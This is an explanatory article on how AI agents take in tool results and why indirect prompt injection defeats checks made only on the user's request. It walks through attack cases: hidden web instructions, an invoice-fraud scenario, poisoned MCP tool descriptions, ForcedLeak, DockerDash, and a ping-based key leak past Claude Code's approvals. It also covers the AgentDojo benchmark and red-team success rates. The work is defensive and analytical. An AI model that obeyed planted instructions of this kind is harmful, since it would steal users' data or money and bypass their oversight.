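# Securing the information an AI agent gathers during its work

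## How an AI agent takes in information while it works

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. On each pass, the model may call a tool, such as a web search, an email client or a command line. The software runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. Companies now sell agents that write code, browse shops, answer mail and move money. Users type a sentence or two and leave the agent to find everything else it needs, so the agent acts mostly on text that its user did not write and may never read. Strangers write some of that text, so an agent's security depends on what it reads while it works as well as on the user's request.

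For example, a user might ask an assistant to pay this week's invoice from a supplier the company has used for years. The assistant can search the company's mailbox, open attachments, look up suppliers in the company's records and order bank transfers. In the harmless case, the invoice is genuine and the supplier receives the right amount.

### The loop, step by step

Before the user types anything, the developer has written standing instructions for the model, called the system prompt, and the runtime holds a description of each tool. The runtime is the ordinary software around the model that runs tools, stores state and enforces permissions. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how a tool call works. The runtime sends the model each tool's name, parameters and behaviour. When the model needs a tool, it produces a structured request with the tool's name and arguments instead of plain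 text. The runtime executes the request and includes the result in the model's next input.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each time, the model either requests a tool call or produces a message for the user, and the cycle goes on until that message comes. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. The invoice needs only four:

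1. The runtime sends the model the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request. The model asks for a mailbox search on the supplier's name. New content enters: the matching emails, with their senders, subject lines and bodies.
2. The model picks out the email with the invoice and asks to open the attachment. New content enters: the text of the invoice, with an amount, a due date and an account number.
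3. The model asks for the supplier's entry in the company's records. New content enters: the entry, with the account number on file.
4. The two account numbers agree, and the model requests the transfer. New content enters: the bank's confirmation or, on a bad day, an error message.

The model then tells the user that the invoice is paid, and the loop ends. The amount, account number and due date all came from tool results, the general name for whatever a tool returns to the agent, and not from the user's request.

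The model stores nothing between passes. Codex resends the whole conversation with every query, and Bolin notes that each new input begins with an exact copy of the previous one. So when the assistant orders the transfer in step 4, its input still contains the emails from step 1, including any unrelated to the invoice.

In longer tasks, tool results become the largest part of the text an agent processes. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of coding agents working on reported software bugs. The average job took 40 steps and 48,400 tokens (a token is the unit of text that a model processes, often a word or part of one). Tool results made up 30,400 of those tokens, the model's own output 13,700, and the initial instructions from developer and user 4,400, or about 9 per cent. Those agents are now at least a generation old,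 but *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in real sessions with newer models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where tool results took the largest share and kept growing.

Some information never reaches the model, though, and some is later condensed. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) describes robot-control agents, running on GPT-6 Astra, that write small programs to do their work. The programs keep interim results in the runtime and return to the model only the feedback the agent requested. Every model also has a context window, a hard limit on the length of its input. As a conversation nears this limit, the runtime usually replaces the earlier part with a summary. In the robot experiments, Codex did this only near 272,000 tokens. Summaries are one kind of intermediate data, which is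 anything the agent or its software produces and reads again later, such as plans, stored notes, shared files, and messages between agents.

### One sequence of text

A model's context is all the text it receives at one step: the developer's instructions, the user's request, and the earlier tool calls and their results. The model receives this text as a single sequence of tokens. OpenAI's guide to harmony, the prompt format of its gpt-oss models, shows the raw input for a conversation in which a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The input contains the system message, the tool definitions, the question, the model's reasoning, its tool call and the tool's output, in that order, and ends with the marker that opens the model's next message. Reserved tokens show where each message begins and ends, and a short header gives its role: system, developer, user, assistant (the model itself)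 or a tool.

Within a message, a language model has fewer cues to tell where one piece of information ends and the next begins. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical tool result, a mailbox search returned as text in which curly braces separate the emails, and colons and quotation marks separate the sender's address from the body. A conventional program reads this text with a parser, which applies the rules of the format exactly, but a language model infers the structure probabilistically and can get it wrong.

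*Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a formula for how an agent picks its next action:

$$a_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid q, h_t, o_t)$$

Here $q$ is the user's task, $h_t$ is the record of earlier reasoning, calls and results, and $o_t$ is the newest tool result. The model draws its next action $a_{t+1}$ from a probability distribution that depends on all three. In this formula $q$ has no built-in authority over $o_t$, so a sentence in an email can shift the distribution just as a sentence from the user can. The pattern of alternating reasoning with tool use goes back to ReAct (Yao et al., 2022).

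Developers try to teach models through training which sources have authority. OpenAI's guide ranks the roles in case their instructions conflict, with system messages first and tool output last. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a document the company uses to train its Claude models, groups tool results, documents and search results as "conversational inputs" and says Claude should treat any instructions in them as information, not commands. These are aims, and Anthropic concedes in the same document that Claude may not always meet them. Conventional software strictly separates program code from data, but Choi and colleagues point out that nothing enforces a comparable boundary inside an agent's context.

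### The channels, and who can write to them

The invoice assistant needed a mailbox, an attachment, a company record and a bank. Other agents draw on many more sources, and the main security question about each is who can add text to it.

| Channel | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Web pages | The site's owner, and on many sites anyone who posts a comment or a review |
| Search results | The authors of the listed pages, since titles and excerpts come from them |
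| Emails and chat messages | Anyone who has the address or belongs to the channel |
| Files and shared documents | The author and everyone with editing rights; for a downloaded code project, its contributors |
| Databases and company records | Staff and systems with write access; also customers and suppliers, if a web form feeds the record |
| Program output | The program's author, and whoever supplied the data that the program prints |
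| Error messages | The tool or service that failed, often repeating part of the input that made it fail |
| Tool descriptions | The provider of the tool, often an outside company |
| Stored notes and summaries | The agent itself, drawing on whatever it read earlier |
| Other agents' replies | The other agent and, through it, anyone whose content that agent has read |

One tool result can contain text from several sources. In an email example from Choi and colleagues, the mail service supplies the message number and the sender's address, while the sender writes the subject and body. Only a few punctuation marks separate the two kinds of text in the agent's context.

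Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because they look like part of the developer's set-up. Many agents discover and call outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Bolin mentions that an MCP server can change its list of tools mid-conversation. Codex's sandbox, which restricts what commands can do on the user's machine, covers only Codex's own command-line tool, so MCP tools need their own safeguards. Replies from other agents can look just as official. According to Anthropic's document, when a Claude agent delegates work to subordinate copies of itself, it should treat their replies as conversational input, not as commands.

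Content is untrusted if someone other than the user or the developer could have written or altered it. By that test, most of what passes through these channels is untrusted, including the genuine invoice, so an agent that refused all untrusted content could not pay a bill. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, tells designers to treat web pages, uploaded documents and emails as hostile. Anthropic asks Claude to use judgement, with reasonable trust in a well-established programming tool and scepticism towards an unreliable website. These positions are less opposed than they sound, because Dehghantanha is advising the engineers who build the runtime, while Anthropic is describing how the model should weigh text it has to use.

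### The usual attacker

Most research on these attacks assumes an attacker with fairly limited capabilities. Choi and colleagues, for example, assume that the agent, its tools and the services behind them are not malicious and work as intended. The attacker cannot tamper with the agent, the developer's instructions or the user's request, but can post a review, comment on a software project or send an email, and wait for an agent to fetch it. The attacker wants the agent to do something its user did not intend. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attack is in content the agent reads rather than in the user's request.

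Such an attacker can target the invoice assistant by emailing a document to the company's mailbox, which takes an email address but no password. Dehghantanha adds that this attacker need not be a user of the agent system, so the victim may fetch the hostile content without any contact with its author.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, attributes the value of so weak a position to a reversal of trust. In principle, the developer ranks highest, then the operator who deploys the agent, then the user, and finally the outside environment. Chu argues that in practice most agents treat what comes from the environment as highly trustworthy, and that their runtimes typically put tool results into the context without marking how far to trust them.

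Dehghantanha lists several stronger attackers. One takes over a service that the agent relies on, such as an email account. Another publishes a tool or software package with a hidden function. An attacker inside the supplier's real email account could send a false invoice from the right address, and a defence that relies on the sender's address would accept it. A test against outsiders alone does not cover these cases.

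### Measuring attacks: the AgentDojo test bed

Studies in this field often report two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes correctly. The two need to be read together, because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero but also completes no tasks.

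Many experiments take both measurements in AgentDojo, a test bed from ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates an office workspace (email, calendar and file storage), a bank, a travel agency and the chat service Slack, and fills them with made-up data. An agent gets a user task and a set of working tools. One banking task, similar to the invoice example, is to pay a bill stored in a text file. Each environment also has a list of attacker goals, from sending a harmless-looking email to leaking a security code or moving money.

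The first version of the test bed contained 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment. The workspace, with 40 tasks and 6 goals, has 240 pairs, the bank has 144, travel has 140 and Slack has 105, for a total of 629 security cases. For each case, the test bed puts the attack text into a placeholder in the simulated data, such as the body of an email. The placeholder is in a spot that an outsider could realistically control and that the agent has to read to do its job.

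Ordinary program code then determines the outcome by checking the state of the environment after the run, for example whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an attack that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

Debenedetti and colleagues report three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it solves the user's task without doing any of the attacker's work. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. The 2024 results are long out of date as a guide to current models, but they still help in learning to read the figures. Claude 3 Opus carried out the attacker's goal in 11 per cent of cases. It solved 67 per cent of tasks with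 no attack present but only 52 per cent under attack, so an attack can fail to achieve its goal and still stop the agent from completing the user's task. Command R+, a model from Cohere, carried out the attacker's goal in just 1 per cent of cases, but it also solved only 25 per cent of the ordinary tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often lack the skill to do what an attacker wants.

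Researchers still use the test bed. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it has more than 900 combinations of user task and attacker goal, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to test 13 models from six providers. The test bed's tasks are short by current standards. The original ones involve at most about 7,000 tokens of data, while the average coding job that Xiao and colleagues measured had 30,400 tokens of tool results. The original version also did not cover a user who gives the agent one task after another without clearing its context.

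A newer test bed, AgentDyn, partly fills the gap. According to *StepGuard* (2026), which uses both, AgentDyn has longer workflows, plans that must change as the work proceeds, and helpful instructions from third parties. A real invoice, for example, often includes a request to quote a reference number with the transfer, and a good assistant should follow it even though it comes from neither the user nor the developer.

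## Why checking the user's request does not protect the agent

An initial check is any control applied before an agent starts work, such as a filter that screens every request to a company's invoice assistant. The filter would rightly pass a request to pay this week's invoice, since the request is harmless. But the assistant then acts on emails, an attachment and a database entry that nobody had fetched when the filter ran, so the filter could not have checked them.

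The argument against relying on initial checks has four premises:

1. An agent's action depends on its whole context, not just on the user's request.
2. Much of that context arrives after the initial checks.
3. Outsiders can write some of it.
4. The model has no enforced boundary between text it should obey and text it should only read.

A safe request therefore does not guarantee that what the agent later does will be safe. Most invoices are harmless, and the argument does not imply that any particular run will go wrong. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that a prompt can meet every security condition when the user issues it and still lead to a violation once text from outside enters the run.

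### What each initial check covers

Initial checks come in four main kinds, and each covers something real for a limited time.

| Check | What it covers | When the guarantee expires |
|---|---|---|
| Request filter | The wording of the user's message | When the first tool result enters the context |
| Tool review | The tool's code and description at the time of review | When the provider changes either one; it never covers the content the tool fetches |
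| Permission grant | Which tools, files and accounts the agent may use | When the agent starts to serve a purpose the user did not have in mind, although the access itself continues |
| Plan approval | The steps listed in the plan | At the first step or value that the plan leaves open |

Request filters come from chatbots, where they make more sense. As Chu observes, a plain language model takes one input and returns one output, so filters on both ends cover it. In the invoice job, the request filter protects the agent only until the mailbox search in step 1 returns text that the filter hasn't checked.

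Reviewing an agent's tools catches many problems, but not all of them. OpenClaw, an agent framework, has a public registry where anyone can publish add-ons called skills. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers planted hundreds of malicious skills there, and cites an audit that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1 per cent of 42,447 skills. The paper also warns that inspecting code before installation can miss behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances. Even an email tool that is well written and has no malicious code will still deliver a hostile email to the agent.

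*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares agents with phone apps to explain why permission grants suit agents badly. An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and the user can approve them at installation. An agent's task changes with each user request, so permissions broad enough to cover all of next month's requests are broader than today's request needs.

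In one of the paper's case studies, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places. But its developers had mistakenly exempted ping, a command that tests whether another computer responds. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent, using only the permissions it already had, read secret keys from a settings file and send them to an attacker's server in the address lookup that ping triggers.

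Plan approval goes further by constraining the agent's actions and their order. For the invoice, a manager might approve four steps: search the mailbox, open the attachment, look up the supplier, and pay. If the runtime enforces the plan, instructions in an email cannot add a fifth step. But the manager approves the payment without seeing the amount or the account number, because the assistant has not yet read them.

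### Objections to the premises

The first premise holds because the model's choice of each action depends on more than the user's task. It also depends on the record of earlier steps, to which *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) adds the agent's memory, which persists between sessions. Of these, only the user's request is fixed when the work starts. The paper also considers the state of outside systems, the list of currently authenticated sources, and the permissions between sources when deciding whether an action is authorised. These can also change as the agent works, so a verdict at step 1 may no longer hold at step 20.

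Some systems weaken this premise by deriving the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything else. Qu and colleagues accept that this stops untrusted content from changing which tools the agent calls. But it also makes the agent less flexible. If a user asks it to deal with whatever in the inbox looks urgent, the system can't plan the calls from the request alone, and if it reads the inbox first, outsiders can influence the plan. Even with a fixed plan, the values that go into each call, such as the account number, still come from the documents.

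The third premise fails for an agent that reads only closed sources. For example, a company might run an agent on its own sales figures, with no web access or mailbox. If no outsider can write to those figures, the argument does not apply. But a source can look closed even though outsiders can write to it. In one of Qu and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to debug a local application and email a report to a teammate. The task seems to involve no public sources, but a log file contains a planted instruction, and the agent emails the report with passwords or keys from the application's settings in it. It is easy to mistake a log for a closed source, because programs often log what strangers send them.

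A closed system can also leak information without an attacker. Siu and colleagues imagine a legal research agent that helps an attorney on Monday with a brief involving a witness whose identity is sealed. On Friday, an attorney from another team asks the same agent an unrelated question about precedent, and the answer includes the witness's name. Both requests were clean, so the example is another reason not to infer a safe action from a clean request, though it falls outside the four-premise argument.

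Researchers dispute the fourth premise most in practice, because models have become much better at ignoring orders in what they read. The case for it is based on how models work. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who said that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". SQL injection is a similar attack, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it with prepared statements, which send the command and the data to the database separately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that language models have no equivalent, since they process trusted and untrusted text as one stream of tokens.

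The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* therefore classifies the problem as a "confused deputy", a privileged program tricked into acting for someone who lacks its privileges. The invoice assistant is one because it can order bank transfers that a stranger emailing it could not order directly. The agency advises reducing the risk and the impact instead of waiting for a fix, and reconsidering whether to use a language model at all where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

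Training a model to ignore embedded instructions could protect an agent as well as a boundary would, if the model ignored them often enough. But a model that ignored all of them would be a poor assistant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that agents are meant to follow tool descriptions and installed skills, and a user may tell an agent to follow a recipe on a web page. The model has to judge which embedded instructions to follow, and attackers target that judgement.

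### GPT-5.6: attacks in the chat and attacks through tools

OpenAI measured how reliable that judgement is in a set of prompt-injection tests, and added the results on 3 August 2026 to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the models Sol, Terra and Luna. The attacker in these tests is GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find successful attacks. In the direct tests, the attacker acts as a user of the chat and tries to get round constraints in higher-priority messages, such as the developer's instructions. In the indirect tests, the attacker uses content from a third-party tool to try to make the model do something outside the user's request. The attacker controls a single message in both. OpenAI reports the attack success rate per attempt, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of queries to the model under test.

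About 0.05 per cent of the direct attacks on Sol succeeded, or about one in 2,000. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company's account of the attacking model, also gives this figure. The indirect attacks, which came through tools, succeeded more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the card's success rates for these as 3.77 per cent against Sol (about one in 27), 3.32 per cent against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna.

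That is a ratio of about 75, but the channel may not account for all of it. The two tests use different scenarios and goals, and the indirect set may be harder. The figures also depend heavily on the attacker. When OpenAI had GPT-Red and human testers attack the older GPT-5.1 through its tools, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios and the humans in 13 per cent. OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the new models had practice against this attacker. TechRepublic cautions that none of these numbers is the probability of a breach in real use, since every test case contains an attack and most emails do not.

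Another part of OpenAI's card shows how much the choice of attack matters. Sol scored a perfect 1.000 against known attacks planted in the output of connectors, which link the model to outside services, but 0.910 against stronger versions aimed at search and function calls.

Even with these reservations, the results weaken the case for relying on a request filter. The filter checks the user's request, where Sol already resists nearly all attacks. In the invoice case the user is honest, so the request contains no attack. Training keeps narrowing the gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next model resists 99.79 per cent of indirect attacks, up from 96.23. About one attack in 480 still works, and nothing in the runtime stops it.

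### Moving the filter to every tool result

Many defences deal with content that arrives after the initial check by checking again whenever content arrives. This is the best answer to the second premise, but it also supports the main point, because filtering each result would be unnecessary if the initial check were enough.

A filter's usefulness depends on whether it can recognise an attack from the text, and Siu and colleagues doubt that it always can. For each of the 45 attacker goals in AgentDojo and WASP, a test bed for web-browsing agents, one of them came up with a situation in which an honest user would ask for the same thing. For example, changing the recipient of a recurring payment is an attack in AgentDojo, but a tenant would also do this when the landlord switches banks. Moving $30,000 in transfers of under $10,000 each looks like a way to avoid attention, but a bank's daily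 limit could force a house buyer to do the same.

Some of the 45 scenarios are far-fetched, such as forwarding a login code to a "trusted partner", and an innocent reading can be possible without being common. The argument is also weaker against a filter that takes the text's source into account, since a command to change a payment is ordinary in a user's message but suspicious in a restaurant review. But a filter that blocked every third-party instruction would also block the supplier's request to quote a reference number. To distinguish that request from the suspicious command, the filter needs information about what the user asked for and who has authority over what, and the text of the tool result contains neither.

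### How small risks add up

A filter on each result also has to succeed many times in a row. Suppose that each tool result has a 0.1 per cent chance of carrying an attack that the filter misses and that then works on the model. The number is purely illustrative. One way to reach it is for one result in 100 to carry an attack, for the filter to miss one attack in five, and for the model to follow half of those it reads: 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.001. If the results are independent and all have the same risk $r$, the chance that at least one attack succeeds over $n$ results is

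$$P = 1-(1-r)^n$$

because $(1-r)^n$ is the chance that every one of them passes without harm. With $r = 0.001$:

| Tool results read | Chance of at least one successful attack |
|---|---|
| 4 (the invoice job) | 0.4% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

A single request to a coding agent can set off hundreds of tool calls, so the lower rows are plausible. To keep the risk over 1,000 results below 1 per cent, the risk per result would have to be about one in 100,000.

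The assumption that the results are independent is weak, because if one attacker has pasted the same text into many pages, a model that ignores it once will probably ignore it again. At the extreme, if the attacks in all the results succeed or fail together, reading 1,000 results is no riskier than reading one, and the total risk stays at 0.1 per cent. Without assuming independence, the total risk is between $r$ and $n \times r$, or between 0.1 and 10 per cent for 100 results.

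Repeated attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol give a rough idea of how risk accumulates in practice. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a single attempt succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0 per cent of the time, a more than sixfold increase. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 38 per cent. It was probably lower because successes cluster in the scenarios where the model is weak. Repeated attempts by an attacker differ from successive tool results in one job, but the cumulative risk is calculated in the same way.

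Other dependencies raise the risk. Each result stays in the context, so text that triggers no action at step 3 may still affect how the model reads step 30. Siu and colleagues make the related point that a violation at one step corrupts the context for every step after it. Attackers can also rehearse. OpenAI let GPT-Red practise on a simulated copy of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office, then turned it on the live agent. GPT-Red got the agent to cut an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. An average rate over ordinary web pages is therefore the wrong number to put into the formula when the attacker has practised on a copy of the agent.

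### What security would require

If checks at the start are not enough, someone has to specify security requirements that apply throughout the run. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* borrows a rule from operating systems called complete mediation, which requires trusted software outside the model to check every access request against a policy before allowing it. This rule determines when to check, but the policy still has to define which actions are safe.

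Qu and colleagues propose a definition that starts from compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. A compiler is correct if the translated program behaves as the source code prescribes. An agent likewise translates a user's intention into tool calls, and Qu and colleagues call it secure if what it executes faithfully reflects that intention. They name this intent-to-execution integrity. Three of its conditions concern untrusted data:

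- **Instruction integrity.** Every action must trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. The user may delegate, for example by telling the agent to follow a recipe, and the recipe then has authority within that task. An assistant that forwards the company's mailbox because an email told it to violates this condition.
- **Data-flow integrity.** Data that goes into a tool call must respect rules about where it came from and where it may go. The runtime marks sensitive data when the agent reads it, keeps the marks across sessions, and blocks calls that would carry the data to an unauthorised destination. An assistant could pay the right invoice and still violate this condition by attaching another supplier's bank details to the receipt.
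- **Judgment integrity.** The agent's decisions must not change because someone added material that has no bearing on the right answer.

Qu and colleagues put the last condition into a formula. Let $q$ be the user's query, $d$ the untrusted data that the agent has to read, and $J(q,d)$ its decision. Let $\delta$ be an addition to the data that would not change the answer of a correct reasoner. Then for every such $\delta$,

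$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d)$$

One example is an agent that reviews scientific papers. A sentence claiming that leading experts admire the paper adds nothing to its technical content, so it should not change the review. A filter that looks for orders would miss this sentence because it contains none.

A fourth condition, tool integrity, applies to third-party tools and requires each tool to do what its description promises and nothing else. Qu and colleagues argue that the four conditions together are sufficient. At each step an agent either reasons, constructs a tool call or executes one. Judgment integrity protects the reasoning, instruction and data-flow integrity protect the choice of tool and the values in the call, and tool integrity protects the execution.

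This argument depends on how much each definition covers, and the formula for judgment covers only additions that leave the right answer unchanged. A false account number in an otherwise genuine invoice changes the answer a careful reader of the documents would give, so the formula does not rule it out. A data-flow rule could, for instance by accepting account numbers only from the company's own records, but someone has to think of that rule in advance.

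Qu and colleagues expect critics to call the standard too strong for practical systems, but they defend it as an ideal to measure defences against. None of the eleven defences they assess meets all four conditions, and none fully enforces judgment or tool integrity. Instruction and data-flow integrity are easier to enforce because they concern the choice of a tool and the values passed to it, which are structured enough for ordinary software to isolate or label. Labelling requires someone to write a policy for each new tool. They know of no comparable technique for judgment, because an agent reviewing a paper, for example, has to read the paper, including any text its author wrote to sway the review.

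## Instructions planted in what the agent reads

In instruction injection, an attacker places an instruction in content that the agent will read, and the model follows it as though it came from the user or the developer. For example, a researcher could write an order to an AI reviewer into a scientific paper, which is more direct than trying to sway the reviewer with flattery. Instruction injection is one form of indirect prompt injection. In the other form, agent data injection, the attacker gives no order but makes untrusted content pass for trusted data, such as a sender's name.

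In a jailbreak, the user writes the hostile text to make the model break its own rules. In an indirect attack, the user is the victim, as Microsoft (2025) explains in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. The attacker can use the victim's access, which jailbreaking a public chatbot would not provide.

SQL injection, an attack on databases, can be fixed completely because a database reads its input with a strict parser. The attack depends on special characters, such as a quotation mark that ends a customer's name in a web form and lets the rest of the text run as a command. The standard definition of such flaws, which appears in stack.watch's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), describes them as a failure to neutralise these special elements. SQL's grammar defines exactly which characters matter, so a programmer can neutralise them all.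 English has no characters that turn a sentence into an instruction. A request to use a new reference number may be an order to the agent, a note to a colleague or a quotation, depending on who wrote it and for whom. Microsoft points out that even a plain text file can contain an attack.

### The first demonstrations

Until early 2023, most work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which someone else plants instructions in content the model reads. They tested such attacks on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in the user's browser. They put the instructions in invisible comments in pages on their own computers to avoid publishing live attacks.

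In one session, the hidden instruction was to learn the user's real name without raising suspicion. The researchers, posing as a journalist, asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans, job and pen name. Once it had a name, it urged the user to click a link with the name encoded in the address, which would have sent the name to the attacker. Bing Chat generated the small talk and flattery itself, since the instruction specified only the goal.

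Bing Chat's filter was an early example of one that checked only the user's request. Bing Chat would end a conversation if the user typed jailbreak text, but it accepted such text from a web page.

Greshake and colleagues also built mock applications. One read a malicious email, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the message to them, so the attack could spread like a computer worm. An attack on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, worked less well. Instructions in a code comment could influence its suggestions, but much less inside larger programs. These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible on the systems of 2023, but they did not establish how often it would succeed.

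### An attack on the invoice assistant

Suppose an attacker wants money from the company whose assistant pays its invoices. The attack has five stages:

1. The attacker emails the company a routine-looking notice with the supplier's name in the subject line. Among the ordinary sentences is an instruction to send a small test payment to a second account before paying any invoice.
2. Days later, a user asks the assistant to pay this week's invoice. The mailbox search returns the real invoice and the attacker's notice together.
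3. The runtime puts both emails into the context as a tool result. The model should read the sentence about a test payment as a fact about the email, namely that its sender wants one. Instead, the model adds the payment to its task.
4. The model requests two transfers. Both requests are correctly formed, and the assistant has permission to order transfers, so the runtime passes them to the bank.
5. The supplier receives the right amount and the attacker receives the test payment. The assistant tells the user that the invoice is paid, which is true.

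The attack fails if any stage fails. A spam filter may catch the email, the search may miss it, the model may not follow the instruction, or the runtime may ask the user to confirm a new payee. Laboratory tests usually skip the first two stages. AgentDojo, for example, puts the attack text where the agent has to read it, so its attack success rate measures how often an agent acts on an attack it has read. That rate is higher than the chance that any one email to a company leads to a theft, but an attacker can send a thousand such emails for almost nothing.

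### Routes into the context

Many agents work from a web page's source or from text extracted from it, so they read planted instructions that visitors never see. These can be hidden in comments left for programmers, descriptions meant for search engines, white text on a white background or the technical headers that a server sends ahead of the page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 15,387 confirmed planted instructions, about 70 per cent of them in parts of the page that browsers do not display. Hiding an instruction keeps visitors from noticing it, but agents can also follow visible ones.

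Emails can also carry hidden instructions, since most are written in HTML, like web pages. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test in which invisible text took control of an email summariser. The summariser had no defences, so the test provides little evidence about commercial products, but it shows that a recipient could look at the email and see nothing wrong.

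Attackers can plant instructions in many parts of a code project. A coding agent reads comments, documentation and bug reports to learn how a project works, and legitimate ones also contain many instructions, such as to run the tests before submitting a change. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), a summary of a white paper by Noma Security, describes a case called DockerDash. An attacker published a Docker image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) with an instruction in its descriptive data. When Docker's AI assistant inspected the image, it ran the attacker's commands on the developer's machine. In another case, a malicious pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) hijacked Amazon Q's code editor extension and instructed it to wipe the user's files and cloud resources.

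Error messages are a less obvious route. If the invoice assistant's file converter rejects an attachment and repeats the attachment's title in the error, the attacker's words reach the model in a message from the company's own software. Agents also have good reason to act on error messages, because genuine ones often include a fix, such as installing a missing package.

In both the converter example and the Docker case, the tool that delivers the attack is honest and works correctly. Help Net Security describes two more cases of this kind:

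- In ForcedLeak, the attacker filled in a public sales-enquiry form, which created a record in the customer database of a company using Salesforce. When an employee asked Salesforce's agent to process the enquiry, the agent followed the instructions in the record, looked up sensitive data and sent it out inside the address of an image.
- In ContextCrush, a developer asked the coding agent Cursor for help, and Cursor fetched documentation from a library that an attacker had poisoned. The agent then read local files and copied their contents to a public bug report under the attacker's control.

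In both cases, the hostile text came from someone who was merely allowed to fill in a form or contribute a page.

### Poisoned tool descriptions and contaminated outputs

A dishonest tool provider can also put the instruction in the tool's description. Google Chrome's (2026) security guidance for WebMCP, a technology that lets a website offer tools directly to an agent in the visitor's browser, distinguishes malicious manifests from contaminated outputs. A malicious manifest has hidden instructions in a tool's name, description or parameters. A contaminated output is a response from an otherwise trustworthy site that includes hostile text from a third party, such as a user comment. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025), a presentation by a Microsoft engineer, makes the same distinction.

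| | Poisoned description | Contaminated output |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The tool's provider | Anyone whose text the tool returns |
| When it enters the context | When the agent loads the tool | When the agent calls the tool |
| Must the agent call the tool? | No | Yes |
| Can a review before use find it? | Yes, unless the provider changes it afterwards | Usually not, because the text may not exist yet |

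A tool description (third row) is in the context whether or not the agent uses the tool, so it can affect how the agent uses every other tool. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) demonstrated this with two experiments on Cursor.

For the first experiment, Invariant Labs built a tool that adds two numbers and also accepts a free-text "sidenote". Invariant Labs put instructions in the tool's description to read two files from the user's computer, pass their contents as the sidenote, and distract the user with an explanation of addition. One file held the settings for the user's other tools, which often include passwords, and the other held a private key for logging in to remote computers. Cursor read the files and sent them to the tool's server.

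Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its confirmation window showed a simplified version of the request. The user saw a request to add numbers and could not see that it included the stolen key.

In the second experiment, Cursor had a trusted tool for sending email as well as the malicious adding tool. This time the adding tool's description claimed that, for technical reasons, all emails had to go to a particular address. When the user asked Cursor to email a named recipient, it used the trusted tool but sent the message to the attacker instead. Cursor never called the adding tool, and the changed address appeared in the session record only in the arguments of the email call. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing.

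Both experiments used a tool that the company wrote for the purpose, and the published account gives examples but no success rates. Developers have since changed both the models and the clients, but an agent still has to trust tool descriptions to some extent, because it learns from them how to use its tools. WebMCP also lets more parties supply tools, because the tools come from websites themselves rather than from an MCP server that the user has to install.

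### EchoLeak: stealing data with one email

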